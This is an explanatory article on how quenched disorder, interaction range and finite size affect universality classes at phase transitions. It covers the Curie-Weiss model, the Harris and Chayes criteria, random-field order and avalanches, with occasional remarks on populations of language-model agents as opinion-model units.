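# How quenched disorder, long-range interactions and small population size break universality, in physics and in populations of AI agents

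## What a universality class is and what it assumes

Universality, in the physics of phase transitions, means that systems made of very different parts behave alike on a large scale near the point where order appears or vanishes. A phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a large system as an outside condition changes smoothly, as when heated water boils or heated iron loses its magnetism. Universality matters outside physics because it bears on whether someone can predict what a large population will do from a few parameters, without simulating each member. The members may be atoms, voters or, more recently, programs built on language models that exchange messages.

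In *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) argued that the large-scale behaviour of human societies depends, in most situations, on a few general features such as symmetries, dimensionality and conservation laws, and hardly at all on how each individual works. They acknowledged that nobody knows the precise dynamics of a single person, and that researchers had justified most of the models by plausibility, with little measurement. The evidence is much firmer for fluids and magnets, and the vocabulary of universality comes from the study of those systems.

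### The Ising model and its all-to-all version

The usual starting point is the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet. It consists of N units on a regular grid, each in one of two states, +1 or −1. Each unit tends to align with its nearest neighbours, while random noise (temperature, in a magnet) disrupts the alignment. If +1 and −1 represent two opinions, the same model describes people who tend to follow the majority of their contacts. The order parameter, m, measures collective order and equals the share of units at +1 minus the share at −1. An even split gives m = 0, and unanimity gives m = 1 or −1.

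The Curie-Weiss model does away with the grid and lets every unit respond to the average of all the others. Pierre Weiss proposed it in 1907 to explain measurements that Pierre Curie had made on iron, nickel and magnetite in 1895, as *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) recounts. It is simple enough to solve by hand. Let K be the imitation strength, meaning how strongly a unit follows the average. A unit that sees the average m picks +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2Km)). This is its response curve. The unit's expected state is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which works out as tanh(Km), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. In an infinite population of identical units the actual average equals the expected state, so a steady population must satisfy

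m = tanh(Km).

With K = 1.5 and a population split 60–40 (m = 0.2), each unit picks the majority option with probability 0.65. If all units update together, the split becomes 65–35, then 71–29, then 77–23, and eventually settles at about 93–7. With K = 0.8, the same 60–40 split gives a probability of only 0.58, and the majority shrinks until the split is 50–50.

The border between the two regimes lies at K = 1. Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski (2013), in *Curie-Weiss magnet*, find it by plotting both sides of the equation. The left side is a straight line of slope 1, and the right side is a curve that leaves the origin with slope K and then flattens. If K is below 1, they meet only at m = 0. If K is above 1, the curve starts out steeper than the line and crosses it again on each side of the origin, which gives two new solutions, one for each possible majority. The solution at m = 0 becomes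 unstable.

How fast order grows past the threshold follows from the approximation tanh x ≈ x − x³/3, valid for small x. Putting x = Km and dividing by m gives 1 = K − K³m²/3, and so

m ≈ √3 (K − 1)^(1/2) / K^(3/2).

Order grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold. The formula gives m = 0.17 at K = 1.01 and roughly double that, m = 0.33, at K = 1.04, which is four times as far from the threshold. The power 1/2 is a critical exponent, the power with which a quantity grows or vanishes near the critical point.

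All this assumes that neither option is favored from the outset. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) note in *Opinion dynamics* that two symmetric opinions correspond to the Ising model without an external field, while an option with a special status, such as the status quo, biases the system. A preference h shared by all units (a common field) changes the equation to m = tanh(Km + h). For K somewhat below 1 and very small h, this gives m ≈ h/(1 − K), so at K = 0.9 the population magnifies the bias tenfold. The magnification is larger still at K = 1. A bias of h = 0.01 would tip a lone unit to 50.5–49.5, but it tips the population to about 65–35. Any common field, however weak, also removes the transition, so that, as Kochmański and colleagues put it, the critical point ceases to exist. Instead, m is nonzero on both sides of the old threshold and changes smoothly, which is called a crossover.

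### Why most details drop out

The square-root law fits real matter poorly. Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, recalls that in 1945 E. A. Guggenheim compared seven fluids near the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, and fitted the difference in their densities with an exponent of 1/3. That the fluids share an exponent is an example of universality. For the Ising model on a flat grid, C. N. Yang's exact calculation gives 1/8. Both values differ from the Curie-Weiss exponent of 1/2, so a theory built on averages alone is missing something.

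This leaves out fluctuations. On a grid, neighbouring units form patches that agree, and the correlation length is the distance over which the states of units are linked. It grows without limit as the system approaches a continuous transition, where the order parameter rises from zero without a jump. In *Phases and phase transitions in disordered quantum systems*, Vojta (2013) explains that some clear fluids turn visibly milky near their critical point because they contain structures about as large as a wavelength of light, roughly a micrometre, even though their molecules are only a few ten-billionths of a metre apart. Patches thousands of molecules across are unlikely to be sensitive to the exact shape of a single molecule.

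Coarse-graining, or renormalization, turns this intuition into a method. Kadanoff's illustration divides a 9-by-9 grid of units into nine 3-by-3 blocks and replaces each block with a single unit, set to the block's majority state. The result is a smaller Ising-like system with slightly different parameters, and the same step can be applied to it again. Close to the critical point, each step with blocks of width ℓ multiplies each parameter by ℓ^y, where the exponent y is specific to that parameter. A parameter with positive y grows with each step and is called relevant, while one with negative y shrinks towards zero and is called irrelevant.

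*From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a graduate course, lists only two relevant parameters for the two-dimensional Ising model: the distance from the threshold, with y = 1, and the common field, with y = 15/8. Extra couplings between second-nearest neighbours or among groups of four units are irrelevant. The table shows how some starting values change when units are grouped into blocks of width 3. The y of −1 in the last column is only an illustration.

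| Steps | Old units per block side | Distance from threshold (y = 1) | Common field (y = 15/8) | Irrelevant coupling (y = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.000008 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.027 | 0.0005 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.0007 |

A coupling that began as the largest number in the row has all but vanished after six steps, while a field a thousand times smaller than the distance from the threshold has nearly caught up with it. (The constant factors hold only while the numbers are small, so the last row is a rough guide.)

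The same calculation gives the exponents. A distance of 0.001 grows to 1 when the blocks are about 1,000 units wide, and at that scale the system no longer looks critical. The correlation length is therefore about 1,000 units, and in general it varies as the distance from the threshold to the power −1/y, here −1. For the order parameter, the scaling relations that Vojta sets out give an exponent of (d − 15/8)/1, where d is the dimension of the grid. With d = 2 that is 1/8, Yang's value. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because 15/8 itself comes from the exact solution. The advantage is that two numbers determine how every thermodynamic quantity behaves near the critical point.

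A universality class is a set of systems that have the same critical exponents although their small-scale details differ. Under coarse-graining, they all flow to the same end point (the fixed point) when their relevant parameters are at their critical values. If we know only a system's class, we can predict how order will grow past the threshold, but we still have to measure or compute the threshold itself. For the square grid, Lars Onsager's solution puts the critical coupling between two neighbours at ½ ln(1 + √2), or about 0.44. With four neighbours per unit, this gives K = 1.76, well above the Curie-Weiss value of 1. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) uses Onsager's value as a benchmark for language-model agents on the same grid.

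### What fixes the class

A system's universality class depends mostly on its symmetry and dimension. Two-state magnets and boiling fluids share a class because in both the order parameter is a single number that can be positive or negative. Magnets whose units can point in any direction in a plane share a different class with superfluids, liquids that flow without friction, because both have an order parameter with two components.

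Dimension matters because it sets how many neighbours a unit has, and many neighbours average out one another's fluctuations. At or below the lower critical dimension, fluctuations destroy order at any nonzero level of noise, so there is no transition. Above the upper critical dimension, fluctuations no longer affect the exponents, which take the Curie-Weiss values. Vojta gives lower and upper critical dimensions of 1 and 4 for the Ising model, and 2 and 4 for magnets whose units can point in any direction in space.

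Let J be the coupling between neighbouring units in a one-dimensional chain. Keeping only every third unit replaces J with a new coupling J′, where tanh J′ = (tanh J)³. Starting from J = 1, the coupling falls to 0.47 after one step and 0.09 after two. Repeating the step shrinks any finite J towards zero, so the ends of a long enough chain are nearly independent, however strongly neighbours imitate each other.

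The range of interaction also matters. Kadanoff notes that Curie-Weiss theories also work well in fewer than four dimensions if forces reach far enough for each particle to interact directly with many others. The mean-field class consists of systems in which each unit in effect responds to the average of all units, and the exponent of 1/2 belongs to this class.

A system's dynamic class depends on more properties than its equilibrium class does. If units can only swap states, the totals of +1 and −1 stay constant. Such a system has the same equilibrium as one where units flip freely, but it belongs to a different dynamic class (*Novel Dynamical Phenomena in Magnetic systems*, 2016). Systems that never reach equilibrium have classes of their own. Vojta and Sknepnek (2004), in *Critical points and quenched disorder*, use the contact process as an example: active sites activate vacant neighbours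 at one rate and become vacant at another. Once every site is vacant, no site can become active again. The transition between dying out and continuing belongs to a class called directed percolation, which has no counterpart in the equilibrium Ising model. A population of agents need not be in equilibrium either, so the Ising exponents are only a hypothesis for it.

### Fixed differences and passing randomness

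Real units differ, and it matters whether those differences last. Quenched disorder means differences between units or links that stay fixed while the system evolves, whereas annealed randomness is redrawn at each step. A language-model agent usually has both. Its instructions, such as to be stubborn or to prefer one option, are quenched because they stay the same for the whole run. Its next answer is annealed because it is drawn at random from the probabilities the model computes.

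A population of 100 agents can have a contrarian share of 30% in two ways. If the disorder is quenched, 30 particular agents always oppose the group. If it is annealed, all 100 oppose it on 30% of their turns. A head count at one moment looks much the same in both cases, so an observer can tell them apart only by following single agents over time. The annealed agents are still statistically identical, because one can build the 30% into a response curve that they all share. This doesn't work for quenched differences, because each sample has its own arrangement of units, and the theorist has to work out the behaviour of each sample before averaging.

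Whether randomness is fixed or redrawn over time can change the type of transition. In *When Heterogeneity Drives Hysteresis*, Lipiecki and Sznajd-Weron (2025) studied a model in which a voter consults a few neighbours and reacts only if they are unanimous. A conformist adopts their opinion. An anticonformist who already shares it switches to another at random. When each voter's role is drawn at random at every update, order disappears continuously as anticonformity becomes more common. When roles are drawn once and kept, and there are three or more opinions, order disappears in a jump with hysteresis, meaning that the jump happens at a different level of anticonformity depending on whether that level is rising or falling. They found this both on random networks and in all-to-all groups.

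They call the result counterintuitive, since fixed differences normally soften jumps, and with only two opinions the transition is continuous in both versions. *Statistical Physics Of Opinion Formation* (2019) relates this to a long dispute in psychology over whether personality (quenched) or situation (annealed) better explains behaviour, and also finds that the answer depends on the model. These results come from models, with no human subjects, but they show that the two kinds of randomness cannot be treated as interchangeable.

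### The assumptions behind the textbook picture

The account of coarse-graining rests on three assumptions. First, the units are statistically identical, so one block is like any other. Second, their interactions are short-range, so each block interacts only with adjacent blocks and the dimension of the grid is meaningful. Third, the number of units is infinite, so the steps can continue forever. A grid of 81 units is reduced to a single block after two steps, and a finite population can only show a rounded version of a transition.

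Dropping an assumption does not always change anything, because the departure may be irrelevant in the technical sense. When it does matter, the system may move to another class, with a sharp transition and a new set of exponents that is just as universal as the old one. Prediction from a few parameters then still works, but with different numbers. Another possibility is that the exponents vary continuously with some parameter, so one has to know that parameter as well as the class. This happens when a coupling has y = 0 and neither grows nor shrinks. *Universality in the 2d quasi-periodic Ising model and Harris-Luck irrelevance* (2023) cites the Ashkin-Teller model, which is essentially two Ising models coupled on the same grid, as an example. Finally, there may be no sharp transition left, as with the common field above, and therefore no critical exponents.

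These cases are easy to confuse in practice. In each, an experimenter with a narrow range of population sizes can fit a straight line to the data on logarithmic axes and report its slope as an exponent, whether or not a critical point exists.

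## Fixed differences in how strongly units interact

In most real populations, some pairs influence each other more strongly than others. An Ising model can include this by letting the coupling J vary from pair to pair, with every J positive and fixed in time. A magnet has this kind of disorder when non-magnetic atoms replace some of the magnetic ones at random. This disorder favours neither state, because swapping +1 and −1 everywhere leaves the energy unchanged. But the local threshold, the point at which a neighbourhood would order if the whole system were like it, varies from place to place. Vojta (2018), in *Disorder in quantum many-body systems*, calls this random-T_c disorder, after the critical temperature T_c, and distinguishes it from random fields, which do favour one state locally.

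With such disorder, the population still orders when there is little noise and still doesn't when there is a lot, but the transition between these two phases may change. Vojta and Sknepnek recount that physicists at first thought any fixed disorder would destroy a critical point, because different regions would order at different temperatures. In 1974 A. B. Harris worked out when a critical point would survive the disorder.

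### The Harris criterion

A system is clean if all its couplings are equal. At a small distance r from the threshold, the correlation length ξ of a clean system is proportional to r^(−ν). The exponent ν is the 1/y of the coarse-graining calculation, so it equals 1 for the two-dimensional Ising model. Harris's argument, which Vojta sets out in his 2013 lecture notes, compares two quantities as ξ grows.

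Divide the system into blocks of width ξ. The units in a block fluctuate almost as one large unit, so each block has a threshold of its own, which depends on the average of the couplings inside it. In d dimensions a block contains about ξ^d couplings. The average of n independent random numbers scatters in proportion to 1/√n, so the block thresholds scatter in proportion to ξ^(−d/2). The distance of the whole system from its threshold, r, is proportional to ξ^(−1/ν). Dividing one by the other gives

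scatter / distance ∝ ξ^(1/ν − d/2).

If the exponent is negative, the ratio shrinks as the system approaches the threshold. All blocks are then on the same side of their own thresholds, the system looks more and more uniform, and the clean exponents survive. If it is positive, some blocks eventually pass their thresholds while others still fall short, and the system cannot order in the way a clean one does. The clean class is therefore stable if 1/ν < d/2, or

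dν > 2.

In coarse-graining, the relative strength of the disorder is one more parameter, with y = 1/ν − d/2, and we use the criterion to check whether it is irrelevant. The argument depends on blocks interacting only with adjacent blocks, so it does not carry over directly to populations in which everyone responds to everyone.

The table applies it to four clean systems. The magnets' exponents are standard values that Vojta quotes, and the contact process exponent follows from a table in Schrauth, Portela and Goth (2018), *A violation of the Harris-Barghathi-Vojta criterion*. The last column shows how the ratio changes when the correlation length grows a hundredfold.

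| Clean system | d | ν | dν | Change in the ratio | Clean class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg magnet (units point in any direction in space) | 3 | 0.698 | 2.09 | × 0.73 | stable |
| Ising model | 3 | 0.63 | 1.89 | × 1.5 | unstable |
| Ising model | 2 | 1 | 2 | × 1 | marginal |
| Contact process | 2 | 0.733 | 1.47 | × 5.4 | unstable |

The contact process, the model of spreading activity introduced earlier, fails the test in every dimension below four. It also fails by a wide margin, and the margin matters in practice. Suppose the ratio starts at 0.1 on the scale of single units. At these rates it reaches 1 in the two-dimensional contact process when the blocks are about 550 units wide. In the three-dimensional Ising model the blocks would have to be more than ten billion units wide. Weak disorder can therefore be relevant in the technical sense and still invisible in any sample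 that anyone will measure. (Strong dilution shows up much sooner, because the ratio starts closer to 1.)

The two-dimensional Ising model lies exactly on the boundary, where comparing powers cannot show whether disorder changes the critical behaviour. *The quenched-disordered Ising model in two and four dimensions* (Gordillo-Guerrero, Kenna and Ruiz-Lorenzo, 2009) describes two rival hypotheses. Strong universality holds that the diluted model keeps the leading exponents of the clean one, while weak universality holds that they vary with the amount of dilution. The two are hard to tell apart in simulations because a marginal parameter typically adds logarithmic corrections, which look like a small change in an exponent over a limited range of sizes. Schrauth and colleagues list sixteen papers on this case, published between 1981 and 2015, and still classify the result as "marginal".

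According to *Model C critical dynamics of disordered magnets*, Harris did not originally predict new exponents for systems that fail his criterion, and later authors added that prediction. Vojta, in *Rare region effects at classical, quantum, and nonequilibrium phase transitions* (2006), calls the criterion necessary but not sufficient for stability, because it is based only on the average behaviour of large blocks and would not account for any new behaviour in rare, unusually strongly coupled clusters.

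### What replaces the clean class

When disorder destabilizes a clean universality class, a classical system usually moves to another universality class. In the standard example, the three-dimensional Ising model, dilution changes the exponent ν from about 0.63 to about 0.68. The new value is as universal as the old one because the relative disorder grows under coarse-graining but levels off at the same finite value in weakly and moderately diluted magnets. Simulations find the same class whether they delete bonds or atoms.

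The new exponent satisfies the inequality that the old one failed, since 3 × 0.68 = 2.04. The practical difference is modest. Ignoring constant factors, a system 0.001 from its threshold has a correlation length of about 78 units with the clean exponent and 110 with the disordered one. More awkwardly, the blocks never become alike, so two large samples with the same average dilution can give different results at the critical point.

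In other systems the relative disorder grows without limit. Physicists call the end point an infinite-randomness fixed point. The contact process reaches one when sites are missing from the grid at random, or when the rates vary randomly from site to site.

A method called the strong-disorder renormalization group shows how this comes about. Shang-keng Ma, Chandan Dasgupta and Chin-Kun Hu proposed it in 1979 for chains of quantum magnets, and Daniel Fisher developed it in the 1990s. Instead of averaging over blocks, it removes the fastest process in the system, then the next fastest, and so on. In a one-dimensional contact process, there are two possibilities at each step:

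- If the fastest process is one site becoming vacant, at rate μ, that site is nearly always vacant and can be dropped. Its two neighbours can still activate each other through it, at a rate of roughly λ₁λ₂/μ, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the activation rates on either side.
- If the fastest process is activation between two sites, at rate λ, the two are nearly always in the same state and can be merged. The merged site becomes vacant only if both do so in quick succession, at a rate of roughly μ₁μ₂/λ.

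If a site becomes vacant at rate 1 and the activation rates on both sides of it are 0.1, the new activation rate is 0.01. The next such step involving that link may give 0.001 or 0.0001. Because each step multiplies small numbers, the surviving rates spread over more and more orders of magnitude, and the system looks less uniform at larger scales.

The dynamics are much slower at an infinite-randomness critical point than at an ordinary one. At an ordinary critical point, the time a fluctuation takes to die away grows as a power of its width. In the clean two-dimensional contact process that power is about 1.77, so a fluctuation twice as wide lasts about 3.4 times as long. At an infinite-randomness point, the logarithm of the time grows as a power of the width. For example, if that power is 1/2 and a fluctuation 100 units wide lasts about 22,000 time steps (e^10), one 400 units wide lasts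 about 485 million (e^20). The density of active sites also falls more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of time rather than a power of time. Anyone who watched such a population for a realistic period would probably conclude, wrongly, that it had settled down.

Universality still holds in the sense that the relations between logarithms have their own exponents, which within the class do not depend on how strong the disorder was at the start. However, a straight line no longer fits time against size on logarithmic axes.

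### The Chayes inequality

Harris's inequality concerns the exponent of the clean system. A theorem with nearly the same formula concerns the disordered system itself. In *Finite-size scaling and correlation lengths for disordered systems* (1986), Chayes, Chayes, Fisher and Spencer proved that if a suitably defined correlation length diverges at a disordered critical point, its exponent must satisfy

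ν ≥ 2/d.

The reason is that small samples do not reliably reveal small differences. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes on the order of 10,000 tosses, because the proportion of heads in n tosses scatters by about 1/√n. A cube of 10 × 10 × 10 units contains on the order of 1,000 random couplings, so its behaviour does not reliably reveal a shift much smaller than 3% in the parameter that controls them. At a distance r from the critical point, all blocks with fewer than about 1/r² couplings therefore still behave as if they were critical. In d dimensions, such blocks are up to about r^(−2/d) units wide, and the correlation length must be at least that large.

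The result holds for disordered magnets, for percolation (whether randomly open sites or links connect across a system) and for electrons trapped by impurities. It applies even where no clean version of the system exists. *Correlation Length Bounds for Disordered Ising Ferromagnets* (Chayes, Chayes and colleagues, 1989), a later paper by the same four authors, stresses that the result does not follow from Harris's argument. The result also does not settle whether disorder changes a system's universality class, because a system can satisfy the inequality with its old exponents or with new ones.

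There is also some doubt about which length the theorem covers. The 1986 proof uses the largest block in which an event typical of criticality remains likely. The 1989 paper shows that, for disordered Ising magnets, this length grows in the same way as the ordinary correlation length calculated from correlations averaged over many samples. The length over which correlations decay in a typical sample may behave differently, and in one exactly solved model it violates the corresponding bound. *Revisiting the Theory of Finite Size Scaling in Disordered Systems* (1997) argues that averaging over samples itself introduces a length with an exponent of exactly 2/d, which can mask a smaller true exponent.

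The paper illustrates this with two exact examples. Vojta is more cautious about reported violations, because some may come from systems that do not meet the theorem's assumptions or from measurements too far from the critical point.

### Disorder with a pattern

Harris's argument depends on the 1/√n rule, which holds only if the couplings in a block vary independently. If block averages instead scatter as ξ^(−w) with a different power w, the same comparison gives the condition wν > 1, so the arrangement of the differences can matter as much as their size. J. M. Luck proposed a criterion of this general kind in 1993 for quasicrystals and other non-repeating structures.

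| Arrangement of the disorder | w | Clean class stable if |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from place to place | d/2 | dν > 2 |
| Correlations that fall as distance^(−a), with a < d | a/2 | aν > 2 |
| Constant along parallel lines | (d − 1)/2 | (d − 1)ν > 2 |
| Random lattice with a fixed total number of links | (d + 1)/2 | (d + 1)ν > 2 |

Abel Weinrib and Bertrand Halperin derived the second condition in 1983. If strong couplings tend to lie near other strong couplings, a block contains fewer independent values than its size suggests, so its average varies more. The clean class of the three-dimensional Heisenberg magnet is stable under independent disorder, but becomes unstable if correlations in the disorder fall more slowly than distance^(−2.87). Weinrib and Halperin also argued that when correlations fall as distance^(−a), the new exponent is ν = 2/a, so it varies continuously with how quickly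 the correlations fall.

Disorder that is constant along lines is an extreme case. In the two-dimensional Ising model, it lowers the quantity tested by the Harris criterion from the marginal value of 2 to 1, so the criterion clearly fails. This is the McCoy-Wu model, in which couplings differ from row to row but not within a row. It was the first known case of infinite-randomness behaviour.

The effect of disorder depends on how much its block averages vary, which the correlation between two points does not always reveal. *Random wave functions and percolation* (2007) considers regions separated by the zero lines of a random wave. The full calculation gives the ordinary percolation class, even though the correlations decay so slowly that the simple inequality appears to rule it out. This is because the correlations alternate in sign and largely cancel within a block.

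Disorder in a random lattice can be weaker than the variation in neighbour numbers suggests. One such lattice is built by scattering points over a plane, giving each point the territory closest to it, and linking points whose territories share a border. The number of neighbours varies by about 20% around its average, yet simulations of the contact process on this lattice found clean exponents and no sign of logarithmically slow dynamics. Barghathi and Vojta (2014) explained why in *Phase transitions on random lattices*. The links divide the plane into triangles, which fixes the average number of neighbours at exactly 6. A point with many neighbours must therefore have points with few neighbours close by, so deviations cancel inside a block and only those at its edge remain. A block of width L has about L edge triangles, whose random contributions add up to about √L. Dividing by the L² points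 in the block gives a scatter of L^(−3/2), compared with L^(−1) for independent disorder. In their simulations, the scatter fell as L^(−1.501) and L^(−1.001), respectively. For the contact process, the modified product is 3 × 0.733 = 2.2, which exceeds 2, so the clean class is stable.

This protection requires all links to be equally strong. When couplings depended on the distance between points, Barghathi and Vojta saw the contact process cross over to the behaviour of independent disorder. Their explanation does not cover the three-dimensional lattice, where geometry does not fix the number of links, although earlier simulations had found clean Ising exponents there too.

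De Oliveira, Alves and Ferreira (2015), in *Continuous and discontinuous absorbing-state phase transitions on Voronoi-Delaunay random lattices*, confirmed the two-dimensional prediction for directed percolation and one other class. Schrauth and colleagues then found a counterexample. They added random links between second neighbours, which restored the L^(−1) scatter of independent disorder and should have moved the contact process out of its clean class. On lattices up to 6,000 units wide, all the exponents they measured still agreed with the clean values. They could not exclude a change at extremely long times. But at the rate in the first table, the relative disorder should grow about sixteenfold between single units and blocks 2,000 units wide, so it would have had to start very weak for its effect to go undetected.

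Schrauth and Portela (2019), in *Universality of continuous phase transitions on random Voronoi graphs*, removed the variation in neighbour numbers by using an irregular network in which every site has exactly three neighbours. Both the Ising model and the contact process kept the universality classes they have without disorder. The contact process result is stronger evidence, because disorder is marginal for the Ising model and would change its behaviour only slowly in any case. They regard a complete criterion for random lattices as an unsolved puzzle.

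The test can also wrongly predict that disorder is harmless. *Harris criterion on hierarchical lattices* gives examples, on artificial lattices built by repeated substitution, where the clean system passes the test but disorder is relevant anyway, though according to the paper, the criterion probably holds on regular lattices. *Harris-Luck criterion in the plateau transition of the Integer Quantum Hall Effect* (2024) covers a more physical case, a model of electrons in a thin layer under a strong magnetic field. With ν ≈ 2.56 in two dimensions, dν is about 5.1 and extra disorder should be harmless, yet several papers report that an irregular network changes the exponent. These disputes are over which universality class the transition belongs to, and nobody claims that the sharp transition disappears. The size of the differences between units is not enough to determine the class.

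## Fixed individual preferences

Unlike unequal couplings, random fields give each unit a lasting preference for one state. These preferences vary between units and average to zero over the population. Some voters have a fixed leaning to the left or right, for example, and a persona can give a language-model agent a similar leaning. Random fields are more destructive than unequal couplings because they can remove the ordered phase as well as change the transition into it.

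### How weak preferences break up order

In 1975 Yoseph Imry and Shang-keng Ma worked out when a population with weak random fields can still agree. Suppose every unit on a grid is at −1, and consider a region L units wide whose preferences happen to lean towards +1. It contains about L^d independent preferences of typical size s, so their sum is about sL^(d/2), by the same square-root rule as in Harris's argument. Flipping the region gains energy in proportion to that sum. It also creates a wall of about L^(d−1) links between units that now disagree, and each of them costs 2J, where J is the coupling. The comparison is therefore

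gain / cost ∝ (s/J) L^(1 − d/2).

In a one-dimensional chain the wall consists of two links however long the region is, so the energy needed to create it stays at 4J, while the field energy saved by flipping the region, 2s√L, grows with L. With s = 0.1J the two are equal at L = 400, and the chain breaks into domains of roughly that length. Any random field, however weak, destroys order below two dimensions. In three dimensions the ratio of the energy saved to the wall energy falls as 1/√L, so large regions are less likely to flip than small ones, and order survives weak fields but not strong ones.

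Random fields disrupt order more easily when units can point in any direction. The wall can then spread over the whole width of the region, with neighbours differing by an angle of only about 1/L. Each link adds energy in proportion to 1/L², so the total over L^d links scales as L^(d−2). In fewer than four dimensions, the gain from following the random fields grows faster than this total as L increases. Arbitrarily weak random fields therefore destroy the order in a three-dimensional magnet of this kind, while a three-dimensional Ising magnet stays ordered when the fields are weak.

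In two dimensions, the energy an Ising domain saves by matching local preferences and the energy its wall adds both grow in proportion to the domain's size L, so the simple argument is inconclusive. *Random Field Ising Model* explains that the wall can also bend to follow favourable preferences along its path, and that the argument implies no order once this roughness is included.

For several years many physicists doubted the argument. A rival calculation, called dimensional reduction, matched a random-field system in d dimensions to a clean one in d − 2. It implied that a three-dimensional Ising magnet with random fields has no order, because a clean Ising chain has none. Experiments seemed to support both sides, because samples cooled in a magnetic field showed no long-range order and samples cooled without one did. John Imbrie, and later Jean Bricmont and Antti Kupiainen, settled the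 theoretical question by proving that order exists in three dimensions, as *50 years of correlations with Michael Fisher and the renormalization group* (2023) recounts. Random fields also raise the upper critical dimension from 4 to 6, so fluctuations matter in more dimensions than in clean magnets.

Michael Aizenman and Jan Wehr gave the proof for low dimensions in 1989, in *Rounding of first-order phase transitions in systems with quenched disorder*. They showed that a two-dimensional Ising model with random fields has only one equilibrium state, so conditions at its edge cannot select a majority deep inside. For units with continuous directions, they ruled out order in up to four dimensions. Their theorem also covers random couplings. In two dimensions, fixed randomness removes any jump in the quantity it acts on. According to *Effects of Quenched Randomness on Classical and Quantum Phase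 Transitions* (2010), the proof turns Imry and Ma's two energy estimates into rigorous bounds that would contradict each other if a jump existed.

These are statements about infinite systems. In *Quantitative disorder effects in low-dimensional spin systems*, Dario, Harel and Peled (2021) proved that, for two-dimensional systems in general, the influence of the edge falls with size L at least as fast as an inverse power of log log L. But log log L rises only from 1.5 to 2.6 as L goes from a hundred to a million. The true decay may be much faster, but this general bound doesn't rule out that a grid of ordinary size will look ordered.

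The argument changes if preferences cluster, for example when neighbours share a regional loyalty. If correlations between preferences fall as distance^(−a), with a smaller than d, Vojta's condition for order to survive is a > 2. Correlations that decay more slowly would destroy order even in three dimensions. Long-range interactions help order survive because they raise the energy of the wall. *Random field Ising model* (2011), a separate paper with nearly the same name, gives a wall energy of L^(d−σ) for such interactions, so order can survive even in a one-dimensional chain if σ is below 1/2.

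### Preferences when everyone sees the average

With all-to-all contact there are no walls. Dissenters face the average of the whole population, and it makes no difference whether they are neighbours. Let f be a unit's preference and p(f) the distribution of preferences, with f measured in the same units as m. A preference of 0.3 for +1 then exactly offsets a 65–35 majority for −1. Averaging the response curve over all preferences gives

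m = ∫ p(f) tanh(K(m + f)) df.

*Destruction of First-Order Phase Transition in a Random-Field Ising Model* (Crokidakis and Nobre, 2007) derives an equation of this form and expands it for small m to locate the threshold. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) preferences of width 0.3, the threshold is K ≈ 1.10, compared with 1 for identical units. It is higher because units with strong preferences hardly respond to the majority, so the others have to imitate more strongly.

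Preferences can prevent order even without any noise. In the noiseless limit, where K is infinite, a unit simply picks +1 if m + f is positive. Suppose m is positive. Units with preferences above m pick +1 and units with preferences below −m pick −1, and the two groups cancel because the distribution is symmetric. Everyone in between follows the majority, so m equals the share of units whose preferences lie between −m and m. For a Gaussian distribution of width s this share is

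m = erf(m / (s√2)),

where erf, the error function, is another S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Its slope at the origin is 2/√π, so the right-hand side starts with slope √(2/π)/s. As in the Curie-Weiss model, a majority can sustain itself only if this slope exceeds 1, which requires

s < √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

Dahmen and Sethna, in *Hysteresis, Avalanches, and Disorder Induced Critical Scaling*, give the same critical width. Keeping the next term of the expansion yields m ≈ s√6 (1 − s/0.80)^(1/2) just below it. The exponent is 1/2 again, so by this measure all-to-all contact keeps the population in the mean-field class despite its fixed differences. At s = 0.78 the formula gives a majority of about 64–36, and at s = 0.6 the full equation gives 92–8. (In a small population the preferences rarely average to exactly zero, which leaves a net bias.)

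### Sudden jumps and smooth shifts

Adding a common field h (a preference shared by all) changes the equation to m = erf((m + h)/(s√2)). Here h rises slowly, as when a price falls or the law gradually changes. The table gives the percentage of units at +1 for two populations that both start far on the −1 side.

| Common field h | Width 0.6 | Width 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 5% | 33% |
| 0 | 8% | 50% |
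| 0.05 | 12% | 59% |
| 0.09 | 18% | 66% |
| 0.10 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.20 | 97% | 77% |

When the outside pressure rises slightly, from h = 0.09 to h = 0.10, almost all of the more uniform population switches, while 1% of the more diverse population does. Individual preferences stay the same throughout.

The jump is a chain reaction. When one of N units switches to +1, m rises by 2/N, which tips every unit whose preference lay within 2/N of its switching point. On average there are 2p such units, where p is the density of preferences at that point. *Hysteresis and hierarchies* gives the corresponding condition for a jump, that 2p must be at least 1 at the centre of the distribution when the coupling is 1. With a width of 1.0, 2p is at most 0.80, so each switch sets off at most 0.8 others on average, and the average chain ends within about five switches. With a width of 0.6, 2p is as high as 1.33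 near the centre. The chain reaction starts at h = 0.097, when 2p first reaches 1 and 23% of the units are at +1, and stops only when 95% are.

If the field falls again, the population jumps back at h = −0.097. Between these two values its state depends on its history, so at h = 0 it can be split 92–8 in either direction. Above the critical width this equation gives no hysteresis. Dahmen and Sethna call this absence an artefact of the equation's simplicity, since a variant with continuously varying states has the same exponents but shows hysteresis at every width.

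Physicists call these chain reactions avalanches. At the critical width and field, the number of avalanches of a given size falls as size^(−3/2), so avalanches ten times as large are about 32 times rarer. Over a complete sweep of the field, the number falls as size^(−9/4), so they are about 180 times rarer. In simulations on a three-dimensional grid, the size of the jump grows below the critical width with an exponent of 0.036 ± 0.036 instead of 1/2. This is a different universality class, and its exponent is so small that a continuous onset is hard to distinguish from an abrupt one.

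Avalanches of many sizes are weak evidence that a system is at its critical point. In simulations, Dahmen and Sethna found avalanche sizes that followed a power law over almost three decades, even with the disorder width 40% away from its critical value. They argue that changing the disorder would be a better test. For example, they cite measurements on a thin film of gadolinium, a magnetic metal. Heating the film to a higher temperature before the measurements made it more uniform, and its magnetization then jumped instead of changing smoothly.

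### Two opposed camps

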